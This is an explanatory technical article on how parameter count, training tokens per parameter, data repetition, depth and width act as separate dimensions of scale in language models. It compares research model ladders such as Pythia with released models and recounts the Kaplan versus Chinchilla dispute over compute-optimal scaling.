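# Model size, data per parameter, training duration and depth as separate dimensions of scale in deep learning

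## The quantities that make up scale

In deep learning, "scale" covers several quantities, including the size of the neural network, the amount of data it processes in training and the amount of computation the training takes. Engineers can set many of these quantities separately. Most of the evidence about them comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Small models trained for experiments usually differ from commercial models in several of these quantities at once, so an effect that appears in only one of the two groups may have little to do with model size.

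### Terms and symbols

A neural network is a calculation whose result depends on a set of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights. A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. Here, "loss" without a qualifier means loss on text outside the training data.

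At each training *step*, the computer processes a *batch* of text, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on that batch, and adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. An *epoch* is one full pass over the training data.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of *layers* with the same design. Each token passes through the stack as a vector, a list of numbers of constant length, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The number of layers is the model's depth and the length of the vector is its *width*. An embedding table turns each token into a vector before the first layer, and a second table turns the vector from the last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

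| Symbol | Quantity |
|---|---|
| N | Parameter count |
| U | Unique tokens: the different tokens in the training data, each counted once |
| R | Epochs: passes over the unique tokens |
| D | Training tokens: all tokens processed, repeats included |
| D/N, U/N | Training tokens per parameter, unique tokens per parameter |
| L | Depth, in layers |
| d | Width |

Some of the best-known papers use the same letters differently. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) use D for the size of the dataset, which is U in the table. Their standard run lasted 250,000 steps of 512 passages with 1,024 tokens each. That is about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over a training text of about 22 billion. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) use D for the number of tokens processed. They never repeated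 data, so their D equals U. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) define R as the number of epochs minus one, so R is zero for a single pass. Many papers also write L for the loss.

### Relations among the quantities

Training tokens are unique tokens times epochs:

D = U × R

The number of tokens processed in training, D, equals the tokens per batch times the number of steps, so the same increase in D can come from a longer run, a larger batch or both.

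Depth and width together fix most of the parameter count. In the standard design, a layer has an attention block, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position alone. The attention block consists of four matrices of d × d weights, and the feed-forward block of two matrices of d × 4d. That makes 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights per layer, and so, leaving the embedding tables out,

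N ≈ 12Ld²

Doubling the depth doubles N, while doubling the width quadruples it. Models of similar size can therefore have very different shapes. By this formula, a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 has about 1.3 billion parameters, and one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion. Newer designs depart slightly from the factor of 12. For Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the formula gives 64.4 billion parameters, while the JAX tutorial *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* calculates 68.3 billion, excluding embeddings.

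Training computation, in arithmetic operations, follows from N and D:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting operations per weight for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes the corrections, takes about four.

Both formulas depend on whether N includes the embedding tables, and the choice matters a great deal for small models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released a set of eight public models for research on how models change with size and during training. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-12B*, the description of the largest model, the smallest, Pythia-70M, has 70.4 million parameters, only 18.9 million of them outside its embeddings. The tables make up 73% of Pythia-70M and 4% of Pythia-12B. If N excludes embeddings, the computation formula, 6ND, gives little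 more than a third of the operations needed to train Pythia-70M, by Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts, because it omits the multiplication by the output table and part of the cost of attention. For Pythia-12B it misses about 5%.

The number of tokens per parameter depends on whether the parameter count N includes the input and output embedding tables. Pythia-70M processed 299.9 billion tokens, which is 4,258 per parameter if N includes both tables, 6,713 if it leaves out only the input table, as in *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), and 15,854 if it excludes both. Counting the embeddings can also make loss seem to depend on the number of layers as well as on N, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. When they excluded embeddings, models of different depths fell on one curve, except for those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions.

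One more constraint governs every comparison of sizes. N, D and D/N cannot all vary independently, since any two of them determine the third. An engineer who doubles N has to decide what happens to the rest:

| Rule while N doubles | D | D/N | Computation (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training tokens | unchanged | halves | doubles |
| Same tokens per parameter | doubles | unchanged | quadruples |
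| Same computation | halves | falls to a quarter | unchanged |

All of these count as making the model larger, and a *model ladder*, a set of models of increasing size that share one recipe, can follow any of them. The six sizes in *How to Loop Your Transformer* range from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, with targets of 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. At any one target, the largest model processes about 14 times as many tokens as the smallest. If the figures in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) are right, Alibaba's Qwen3 models keep the token count fixed instead, with every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Going by those nominal sizes, the smallest received 60,000 tokens per parameter and the largest 1,125.

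### The basic scaling law

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts the loss from quantities such as N and D. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of parameter count, data or computation, as long as the other two are plentiful. With enough data, for instance, doubling N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The form in widest use since then comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 models:

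loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, since even with perfect training, a transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from the runs, and the exponents set how fast each penalty shrinks. With β at 0.30, doubling D removes about 19% of this last penalty, and halving it takes ten times the tokens.

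D/N is not a separate input to this equation, but it matters because computation limits the product of N and D. For a given compute budget, the best division between the two is called the *compute-optimal* split. A model trained on fewer tokens per parameter than this split is *undertrained*, and one trained on more is *overtrained*. An overtrained model has not necessarily overfitted its training data.

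As D grows without limit, the data penalty vanishes but the size penalty stays the same. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) uses this to compare a small model with a larger one. If the small model would reach the larger one's loss with unlimited data, extra tokens could close the gap between them. Otherwise, only more parameters will close it.

The equation is a rough summary, and its weaknesses matter for telling the quantities apart. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the equation's predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs it was predicting. Simply adding the two penalties may also be wrong. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) got errors about three times smaller with a formula in which the larger penalty dominates, so that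 whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, limits the run.

The equation also has no term for repeated data or model shape. Muennighoff and colleagues accounted for repetition by replacing D with a smaller, effective number of tokens. The equation still predicts the same loss for two models with equal N and D, whatever their depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) instead fits separate terms for width, depth and data, with exponents of about 1.0, 1.0 and 0.30 respectively. Its fit to 203 data points had an average error of 0.4% on held-out points, which is good evidence that the terms describe those runs but weaker evidence that they describe much larger ones.

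### The Pythia ladder

The Pythia models show how these quantities are hard to separate in practice. Biderman and colleagues trained every size on the same text in the same order, for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or 299.9 billion tokens in total. The tokens-per-parameter figures below are that total divided by EleutherAI's parameter counts.

| Model | N, with embeddings | N, without embeddings | Layers | Width | D/N, with embeddings | D/N, without embeddings |
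|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 70.4 million | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 4,258 | 15,854 |
| 160M | 162 million | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 1,848 | 3,526 |
| 410M | 405 million | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 740 | 992 |
| 1B | 1.01 billion | 0.81 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 296 | 372 |
| 1.4B | 1.41 billion | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 212 | 248 |
| 2.8B | 2.78 billion | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 108 | 119 |
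| 6.9B | 6.86 billion | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 44 | 47 |
| 12B | 11.8 billion | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 25 | 26 |

From Pythia-70M to Pythia-12B, the parameter count with embeddings grows 168-fold, tokens per parameter fall from about 4,300 to 25, and depth rises from 6 layers to 36. If a behaviour appears in the 12B model but not in the 70M model, the cause may be the larger parameter count, the fewer tokens per parameter, or the greater depth. Width and the learning rate also change. Depth is slightly easier to separate from parameter count because it does not rise at every step in model size. The 410M model has 24 layers, while the 1B model has 16. But at the end of training, tokens per parameter are inversely proportional to parameter count, so no comparison among the finished models can separate the effects of these two quantities.

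Biderman and colleagues tested whether the models in their suite answered arithmetic and trivia questions more accurately when the relevant terms were more frequent in the training text. In models of 2.8 billion parameters and up, this correlation appeared after about 65,000 training steps; in smaller models it was largely absent. They call it "an emergent property in larger models" and argue that the suite removes confounding from differences in architecture, data and training settings. That is right for data, but the larger models are also deeper. Every model from 2.8 billion parameters up has at least 32 layers, while the smaller ones have at most 24, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

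The intermediate checkpoints weaken one of the rival explanations, that the correlation appears at a fixed number of tokens per parameter (D/N). The correlation appeared at around step 65,000 in both the 2.8B and 12B models, when the 2.8B model had processed about 49 tokens per parameter (with embeddings) and the 12B model about 12. The 1.4B model had passed 49 tokens per parameter at about step 33,000 without showing the correlation. No single D/N threshold fits these results, which leaves parameter count and depth as candidates, probably along with the length of training.

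Later studies often treat the Pythia models as a test of size alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of the internal mechanisms of language models, uses the five models from 70M to 1.4B parameters to test whether its patterns hold "across model capacity". Across these models, parameters increase 20-fold, but tokens per parameter also fall 20-fold and depth ranges from 6 to 24 layers. These other changes make a pattern that holds across all five models more convincing, but when a pattern breaks, as several do at 70M, it is unclear whether size, tokens per parameter or depth is the cause.

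Models can also differ in how much they repeat their training data. Biderman and colleagues trained a second copy of the suite on the same data with near-duplicates removed. This left about 207 billion tokens, so U is 207 billion, R is about 1.45 and D is still 300 billion. The original data had 334 billion tokens, so training on it stopped before completing one pass. The two copies have the same N, D, L and d, but differ in U, R and the mix of text.

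When researchers vary these quantities separately, model size sometimes matters less than another quantity. Huang and colleagues tested latent feedback, a design that feeds the top layer's output for each token into the input for the next. They trained models of 60 to 778 million parameters on 12.5 to 400 unique tokens per parameter, embeddings excluded, for one to four epochs. With a computation budget equal to two epochs of ordinary training, the design needed 8% more computation than a standard transformer to reach the same loss at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, but 44 to 48% less at 400. The saving varied far more with unique tokens per parameter than with model size. If they had trained models only at 12.5, a useful method would have seemed to waste computation at every size. Any result credited to scale raises the same question of which quantities it depends on.

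## Where research models and deployed models differ

People who doubt that findings from small academic models transfer to frontier models, the most capable commercial systems, usually give three reasons: the small models are undertrained, see the same text many times, and have a different shape. Published parameter and token counts can be used to check each reason. The small models that companies release are not undertrained, but many models that researchers train themselves are, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

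### The census of released models

An appendix to Huang and colleagues' November 2026 latent feedback paper contains a census of 257 base models, which have finished their main training on text but have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The team checked every parameter and token count against its source. Among dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the median number of tokens processed in training per parameter was about 6,800 for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

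The usual reference ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they built to test their compute-optimal split. The three medians are about 340, 52 and 10 times that ratio, so the smallest released models are the most overtrained.

Token counts vary much less than model sizes do, which explains most of the decline in tokens per parameter. At the median ratios, a model with 500 million parameters would train on 3.4 trillion tokens, one with 3 billion on 3.1 trillion, and one with 30 billion on 6.3 trillion. Parameters grow 60-fold over that range while tokens roughly double. Developers seem to give models of every size a similar amount of text, as Alibaba does with Qwen3.

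Reaching a given loss with a small model and extra tokens costs more in training than the compute-optimal split, but developers also pay to run the model for its users. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that counting this cost moves the best choice towards a smaller model and more tokens. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a larger shift when users draw many answers to each question and need only one to be correct.

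Roberts and colleagues report tokens per parameter as if they were multiples of the recommended ratio, which is 20 tokens per parameter. They put Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, and Google's Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B at 857 and 889 times. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, or 286 per parameter, which is 14 times the recommended ratio. The Gemma models come to 43 and 44 times. The error does not affect the scaling laws, which Roberts and colleagues fitted to training runs of known size, but it hides the fact that Llama 2 7B has only about a quarter of the median ratio for its size class.

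Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models need a separate count. Most of their layers replace the single feed-forward block of a dense model with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The weights used to process each token are the model's *active* parameters. The median MoE model in the census processed 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

The number of training tokens per parameter in a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on whether the count includes all parameters or only the active ones. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active, and trained on about 36 trillion tokens. That is 1,180 tokens per parameter, or 10,900 per active parameter. The active count also depends on whether it includes the input embeddings. For a model of 31.75 billion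 parameters, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion active parameters without them and 3.75 billion with them, a difference of 13%.

### Tokens per parameter in research models

Many researchers deliberately train at the compute-optimal ratio. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), a study of how to mix sources of training text, used models of 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters and 14 to 110 billion tokens, or 25 to 27 tokens per parameter. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) trained dense models of 81.8, 193.9 and 998.3 million parameters on 1.6, 4 and 20 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter in each case. These models are not undertrained by the Chinchilla standard, but released models of the same size typically receive 40 to 300 times as many tokens per parameter.

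The constant ratio in that last ladder holds only if N includes the embeddings. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) lists similar models both ways. Its smallest has 9.7 million parameters in total but only 110,900 outside the embeddings, with 3 layers and a width of 48. In its dense models the count outside the embeddings matches 16Ld². The three sizes in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* fit the same expression plus about 200,500 weights per unit of width, which is what two tables for a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens would add:

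N ≈ 16Ld² + 200,500d

By this estimate, only about 14.5 million of the smallest model's 81.8 million parameters are outside the embeddings. Excluding embeddings, the smallest model has about 111 tokens per parameter, compared with 61 for the middle model and 30 for the largest.

Some research runs are far shorter. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), a study of how to set the size of weight updates in MoE models, trains a model with 331 million total parameters on 65.5 million to 1.05 billion tokens, or 0.2 to 3.2 tokens per parameter. A still shorter set of runs trains a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 8.2 million tokens, or 0.007 per parameter. A released model of that size would pass that point in the first 0.001% of its training. Results from such runs describe the very start of training, when two methods may rank differently than they would at the end.

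Research models can also have as many tokens per parameter as deployed models. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens and reports tests of data choices on a 1-billion-parameter model with up to 150 tokens per parameter. The model in *EMO* (2026), an experiment in making groups of experts specialise, has 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters. It processed 1.05 trillion tokens, or 1,050 per active parameter, which is not far below the census median for MoE models. High ratios take less computation when the model is small. One of the best overtrained models from Roberts and colleagues has 37 million parameters, and by the formula 6ND its computing budget allows about 3,100 tokens per parameter. The same budget allows about 5 for a model of 901 million parameters.

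### Models limited by the supply of text

Other research models are limited by the supply of text. In *SozKZ*, Tukenov (2026) trained four models from scratch on Kazakh, a Turkic language with about 22 million speakers. After cleaning, 18 sources yielded 9.0 billion tokens, and every model made one pass over them. The models therefore had 179, 59, 28 and 15 tokens per parameter, from the smallest (50 million parameters) to the largest (587 million). Tukenov places the project in the tradition of overtraining small models, but also notes correctly that the largest is slightly undertrained. To match the median released model of its size, it would need about 4 trillion tokens, about 440 times as much text as he had in Kazakh.

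Accuracy on Tukenov's multiple-choice questions about Kazakh culture rose from 22.8% for the smallest model to 30.3% for the largest (guessing would give 25%). He expects further scaling to help. But his series of models has the same weakness as Pythia's, because as parameters grew twelvefold, tokens per parameter fell twelvefold and the number of layers rose from 8 to 22. His comparison with multilingual models has a similar problem, because Qwen-2.5 0.5B, which scored 31.5%, has slightly fewer parameters than his largest model but was trained on far more text.

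Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, study training when data is scarce. They cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on training quadruples, and they simulate the resulting shortage by limiting their models to 200 million unique tokens. Their model with 300 million parameters did best with 16 epochs, or 10.7 training tokens per parameter counting repeats, but only 0.67 unique tokens per parameter. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters had 0.14 unique tokens per parameter, 140 times fewer than Chinchilla. They describe current practice as about 2,000 tokens per parameter. In the census, typical models below 1 billion parameters are well above that figure, and dense models above 10 billion are well below it.

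Research on how children learn language uses even less text. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained models of 13.9 and 91.6 million parameters on transcripts of speech around young children and on synthetic dialogue. In their main series on real speech, they trained on 25,000 to 3.2 million words for 20 epochs. Counting all 20 epochs, the smaller model processed 4.6 words per parameter at 3.2 million words, and the larger one processed 0.7. At 25,000 words, the larger model processed about 0.005. Since every word produces at least one token, these figures are lower bounds on tokens per parameter.

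Neural language models usually predict text better than models based on word counts, but the order can reverse with data this scarce. Feng and Frank compared their models with a *5-gram* model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences. With the standard training settings, their larger neural model predicted real child-directed speech worse than the 5-gram model did until its training text reached somewhere between 800,000 and 1.6 million words.

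BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, sets similar limits. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), a model may process at most 100 million words in the smallest track and 1 billion in the others, counting repeats. In most cases this means ten epochs over 10 million or 100 million words. To reach 20 words per parameter in the smallest track, a model could have at most 5 million parameters. The organisers introduced the limit partly because entries that used more computation had tended to score higher in 2024. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) describes BLaLM, a 2025 entry that trained for ten epochs in both English tracks.

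A related contest for Chinese allowed more passes over the training data. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that BabyDeBERTa-zh, a 14-million-parameter model trained for 30 epochs, won the language-understanding track.

### The models side by side

The table orders the models roughly by tokens per parameter, with three large open models at the end. N is the total parameter count the developers report, usually including embeddings. For the two models trained on child-directed speech, U, D and D/N are based on words instead of tokens. Dashes mark missing figures.

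| Model | N | U | R | D | D/N | L | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speech, larger model | 91.6 million | 3.2 million | 20 | 64 million | 0.7 | 12 | 768 |
| Child speech, smaller model | 13.9 million | 3.2 million | 20 | 64 million | 4.6 | 6 | 384 |
| BabyDeBERTa-zh | 14 million | – | 30 | – | – | 12 | 256 |
| 300M model of Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million | 16 | 3.2 billion | 10.7 | – | – |
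| SozKZ-600M | 587 million | 9.0 billion | 1 | 9.0 billion | 15 | 22 | 1,280 |
| SozKZ-150M | 152 million | 9.0 billion | 1 | 9.0 billion | 59 | 16 | 768 |
| *Dolma* test model | 1 billion | 150 billion | 1 | 150 billion | 150 | 16 | 2,048 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (MoE) | 6.9 billion; 1.3 billion active | – | – | 5 trillion | 725; 3,850 per active | 16 | 2,048 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | – | – | 36 trillion | 1,125 | 64 | 5,120 |
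| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 30.5 billion; 3.3 billion active | – | – | 36 trillion | 1,180; 10,900 per active | 48 | 2,048 |

OLMoE comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data. U and R are missing for the two Qwen3 models because the single total of 36 trillion tokens does not separate unique text from repeats.

### Repeated data in deployed models

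Both research and deployed models commonly repeat training data. Huang and colleagues describe training on the best sources for several epochs as a common practice, citing the reports on StarCoder 2 (a code model), Microsoft's Phi-4 and MAI-Thinking-1, and Olmo 3 (another open model from the Allen Institute). The Kazakh models, though academic, were trained on each token only once.

Deployed models repeat selected sources, whereas the child-speech models and the usual BabyLM entry repeat the whole training set, so a single value of R describes a deployed model poorly. A deployed model's data mix can also change during a run. After its main training, Olmo 3 trains on another 100 billion tokens, which *Olmo 3* (2025) describes as a separate, higher-quality mixture meant to improve key capabilities.

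The larger difference is in unique tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues calculate that the median dense model between 1 and 10 billion parameters would still have had 260 unique tokens per parameter if it had repeated all its text four times. The 300-million-parameter model in the table had 0.67, nearly 400 times fewer. Findings from that model about repeated data may therefore reflect the 16 epochs, the shortage of unique text, or both.

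### Depth and width compared

The claim that research models differ in shape from deployed models is the weakest of the three, at least for proportions. The ratio of width to number of layers is 64 for both child-speech models, 58 for SozKZ-600M and 128 for the *Dolma* test model. The large open models cover a similar range, with 43 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 80 for Qwen3-32B and 128 for OLMoE. BabyDeBERTa-zh, at 21, is unusually narrow for its depth, and the 331-million-parameter model in *ExpertMuon-Compass*, at 171, is unusually wide.

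The absolute number of layers differs more. The research models in the table have 6 to 22 layers, and the models in *Slicing and Dicing* with up to 53 million parameters have 3 to 5, while the two Qwen3 models have 48 and 64. Depth does not reliably distinguish deployed models from research models, since OLMoE has 16 layers, fewer than SozKZ-600M. If the number of layers has effects of its own, a finding from a 6-layer model may not hold in a 64-layer model with the same proportions.

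Some research models are also a different type from deployed ones. The winners of all three tracks in the Chinese contest were encoders, which represent each word using the text on both sides of it. When an encoder is trained to fill in masked words, its loss is not comparable with next-token loss.

### What closed developers withhold

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training computation, dataset construction and training method from its 2023 technical report on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts (N) or training-token counts (D) for their current flagship models, and neither does Google for its largest Gemini models. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate D/N, and the developers do not release U, R, L or d either.

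Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and layers. *SLEM* (2026), a study of how to merge experts, describes Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B as having 28 layers, a width of 2,560 and about 3 billion active parameters. The weights do not record how many tokens the model processed in training or how many of them were repeats, so those figures have to come from the developer.

Because of these gaps, the census covers only models whose developers report both counts. Its chart uses no reports from OpenAI or Anthropic, and it includes Google through its open Gemma models. The sources also include the Pythia research suite, so the medians describe released models in general, not only commercial products.

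Whether closed models are trained on more tokens per parameter than research models, and by how much, is a guess. Among dense models, the median ratio falls with size. If that trend continues, a very large dense model would have fewer than 210 tokens per parameter, perhaps within a factor of ten of the 20 used in the research ladders. But the median for MoE models is 1,640 per active parameter, and developers who expect heavy use have a reason to train for longer.

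## Parameter count

### More parameters, same tokens

Adding parameters without adding training tokens lowers the loss, but by less each time. In the basic scaling law, increasing the parameter count N shrinks the size penalty, A/N^α, but leaves the data penalty, B/D^β, unchanged because the number of training tokens D is fixed. If α is 1/3 and both penalties start at 0.2, ten times as many parameters cut the size penalty to 0.09, and a hundred times as many cut it to 0.04. The total penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.29 and then to 0.24, but it stays above 0.20 however many parameters are added.

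Kaplan and colleagues saw the same flattening when they limited the amount of unique text. They estimated that a model 8 times larger, excluding embeddings, needs about 5 times as much text to keep limited data from hurting its performance. They also found that larger models reach any given loss after fewer tokens, which made it tempting to use almost all extra computation to add parameters.

### What counts as a parameter

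*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares six common ways of counting parameters, which differ in how they treat the embedding tables and attention. A count may include the input table, the output table, both or neither. The two tables are the same size, so including either one adds the same amount. Some researchers also add a term for attention. It converts the computation needed to compare each token with others in the passage into an equivalent number of weights, although the model has no such weights.

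Lourie and colleagues themselves use an "effective" count, following Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). For their models it comes to

N ≈ 12Ld² + vd + nLd

where v is the vocabulary size (50,536 tokens) and n is the passage length (1,024 tokens). The first term is the layers, the second is the output table and the third is attention. The formula omits the input table because looking up a vector takes almost no arithmetic. Defined this way, N makes the formula C = 6ND accurate even for small models.

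The table applies all six counts to three models from their series, in millions. The figures follow from the published widths and depths.

| What N includes | 2 layers, width 64 | 10 layers, width 512 | 16 layers, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 0.10 | 31.5 | 201.6 |
| Layers and one table | 3.33 | 57.4 | 253.3 |
| Layers and both tables | 6.57 | 83.2 | 305.1 |
| Layers and attention term | 0.23 | 36.7 | 218.4 |
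| Layers, output table and attention term (effective count) | 3.47 | 62.6 | 270.1 |
| Layers, both tables and attention term | 6.70 | 88.5 | 321.9 |

The two tables hold 98% of the weights in the smallest model, 62% in the middle one and 34% in the largest. The largest model is therefore 2,000 times the size of the smallest if N covers only the layers, but 46 times if it also covers both tables. The choice of count can also change whether a model seems undertrained. After 1 billion tokens, the middle model would have 32 tokens per parameter counting only the layers, which is above Chinchilla's 20, but 12 counting both tables as well, which is below it.

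Researchers disagree about how much this matters for scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law with each of the six counts, and every one gave a reasonable fit. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, refitted the runs that Porian and colleagues had published and found that leaving the embeddings out of N changed the result substantially, and more so at larger scales. Lourie and colleagues looked at how well the curve matched the measured losses, while Li and colleagues looked at the optimal model size it implied for a given budget. Two curves can match the same losses almost equally well and still imply very different optimal sizes, because the loss changes little near the optimum.

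### Deriving the compute-optimal split

With a fixed computation budget C, a model with N parameters can process D = C/(6N) tokens, so a larger model has to train on fewer. Substituting this into the scaling law leaves an equation in N alone:

loss = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

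−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

and therefore

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If the two exponents are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of the budget, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the data penalty shrinks quickly with a few more tokens, so most of the extra computation should go to parameters. A small difference between the exponents has a modest effect on the best D/N. With α at 0.35 and β at 0.30, a budget a thousand times larger raises it by a factor of 1.7.

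The minimum is also shallow, so small errors in the measured losses can move the estimated optimum a long way. If both exponents are 1/3, a model with half the optimal number of parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, has four times the optimal D/N, but its total penalty is less than 3% higher.

Some of those errors come from *hyperparameters*, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. The scaling law has no term for them and describes the lowest loss possible at each N and D, so it fits poorly if researchers choose good settings for some sizes and bad ones for others.

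### The dispute over how to scale

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that, for training compute C, the best parameter count (excluding embeddings) grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. A thousand times more compute would then call for about 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as many tokens. They advised developers to train very large models and stop long before the loss levelled off. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 32 times each for the same increase in compute.

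The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling rules give very different parameter counts at large scale. For the roughly 5.9 × 10^23 operations used to train Chinchilla, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives about 816 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, or 0.15 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of computation.

By then developers had already acted on the earlier rule. Porian and colleagues write that it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, which is far too few by the later rule.

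Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning-rate schedule. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan and colleagues timed this decay for very long runs, so their shorter runs stopped before it had any effect. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and others with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the original result, then corrected one feature of the set-up after another. The results in the table are for RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. N excludes both embedding tables in the first row and includes the output embedding table in the other rows.

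| Set-up | Exponent of C in the best N | Best N at Chinchilla's budget | Best D/N across the budgets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 3 trillion | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output table counted | 0.706 | 787 billion | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay timed for each run | 0.571 | 183 billion | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned by model size, no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion | 14 to 16 |

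The first exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 by calculation to account for the effect of their large batches. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted exponent, getting 0.717.

Kaplan and colleagues excluded the output table from both N and the computation. In the series of models that Porian and colleagues trained, this exclusion omits about 10% of the arithmetic for the largest models but about 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to be much smaller and to need much less computation than they did, so the best N appeared to rise more steeply with the computing budget.

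Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the original experiments it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At small compute budgets, the best run would have been shorter than that, so small models needed extra tokens to get through the warmup. The fixed warmup therefore inflated the best ratio of tokens to parameters (D/N) for small models but had little effect on large ones. Porian and colleagues replaced it with a warmup of as many tokens as the model had parameters.

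The batch size caused a similar problem, because with 524,288 tokens in every batch, small models at their best D/N trained for only a few hundred steps. When Porian and colleagues tuned the settings for each model size, the best batch size grew roughly as N^0.7 and the best learning rate fell roughly as N^(−0.36). With small batches, the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, also had to average over more past steps.

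Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected learning-rate decay, but it lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the final set-up reached 0.497 without any decay. Decay lowered the loss, especially for larger budgets, but had little influence on how to divide the budget.

Pearce and Song independently reached some of the same conclusions. According to Porian and colleagues, they reanalysed the Chinchilla data, identified the output table as a cause, and found in experiments on models of at most 5 million parameters that a well-tuned constant learning rate was enough to reproduce the later exponent. They did not identify the warmup problem, and their reproduction of the earlier result gave an exponent near 0.73 instead of 0.88.

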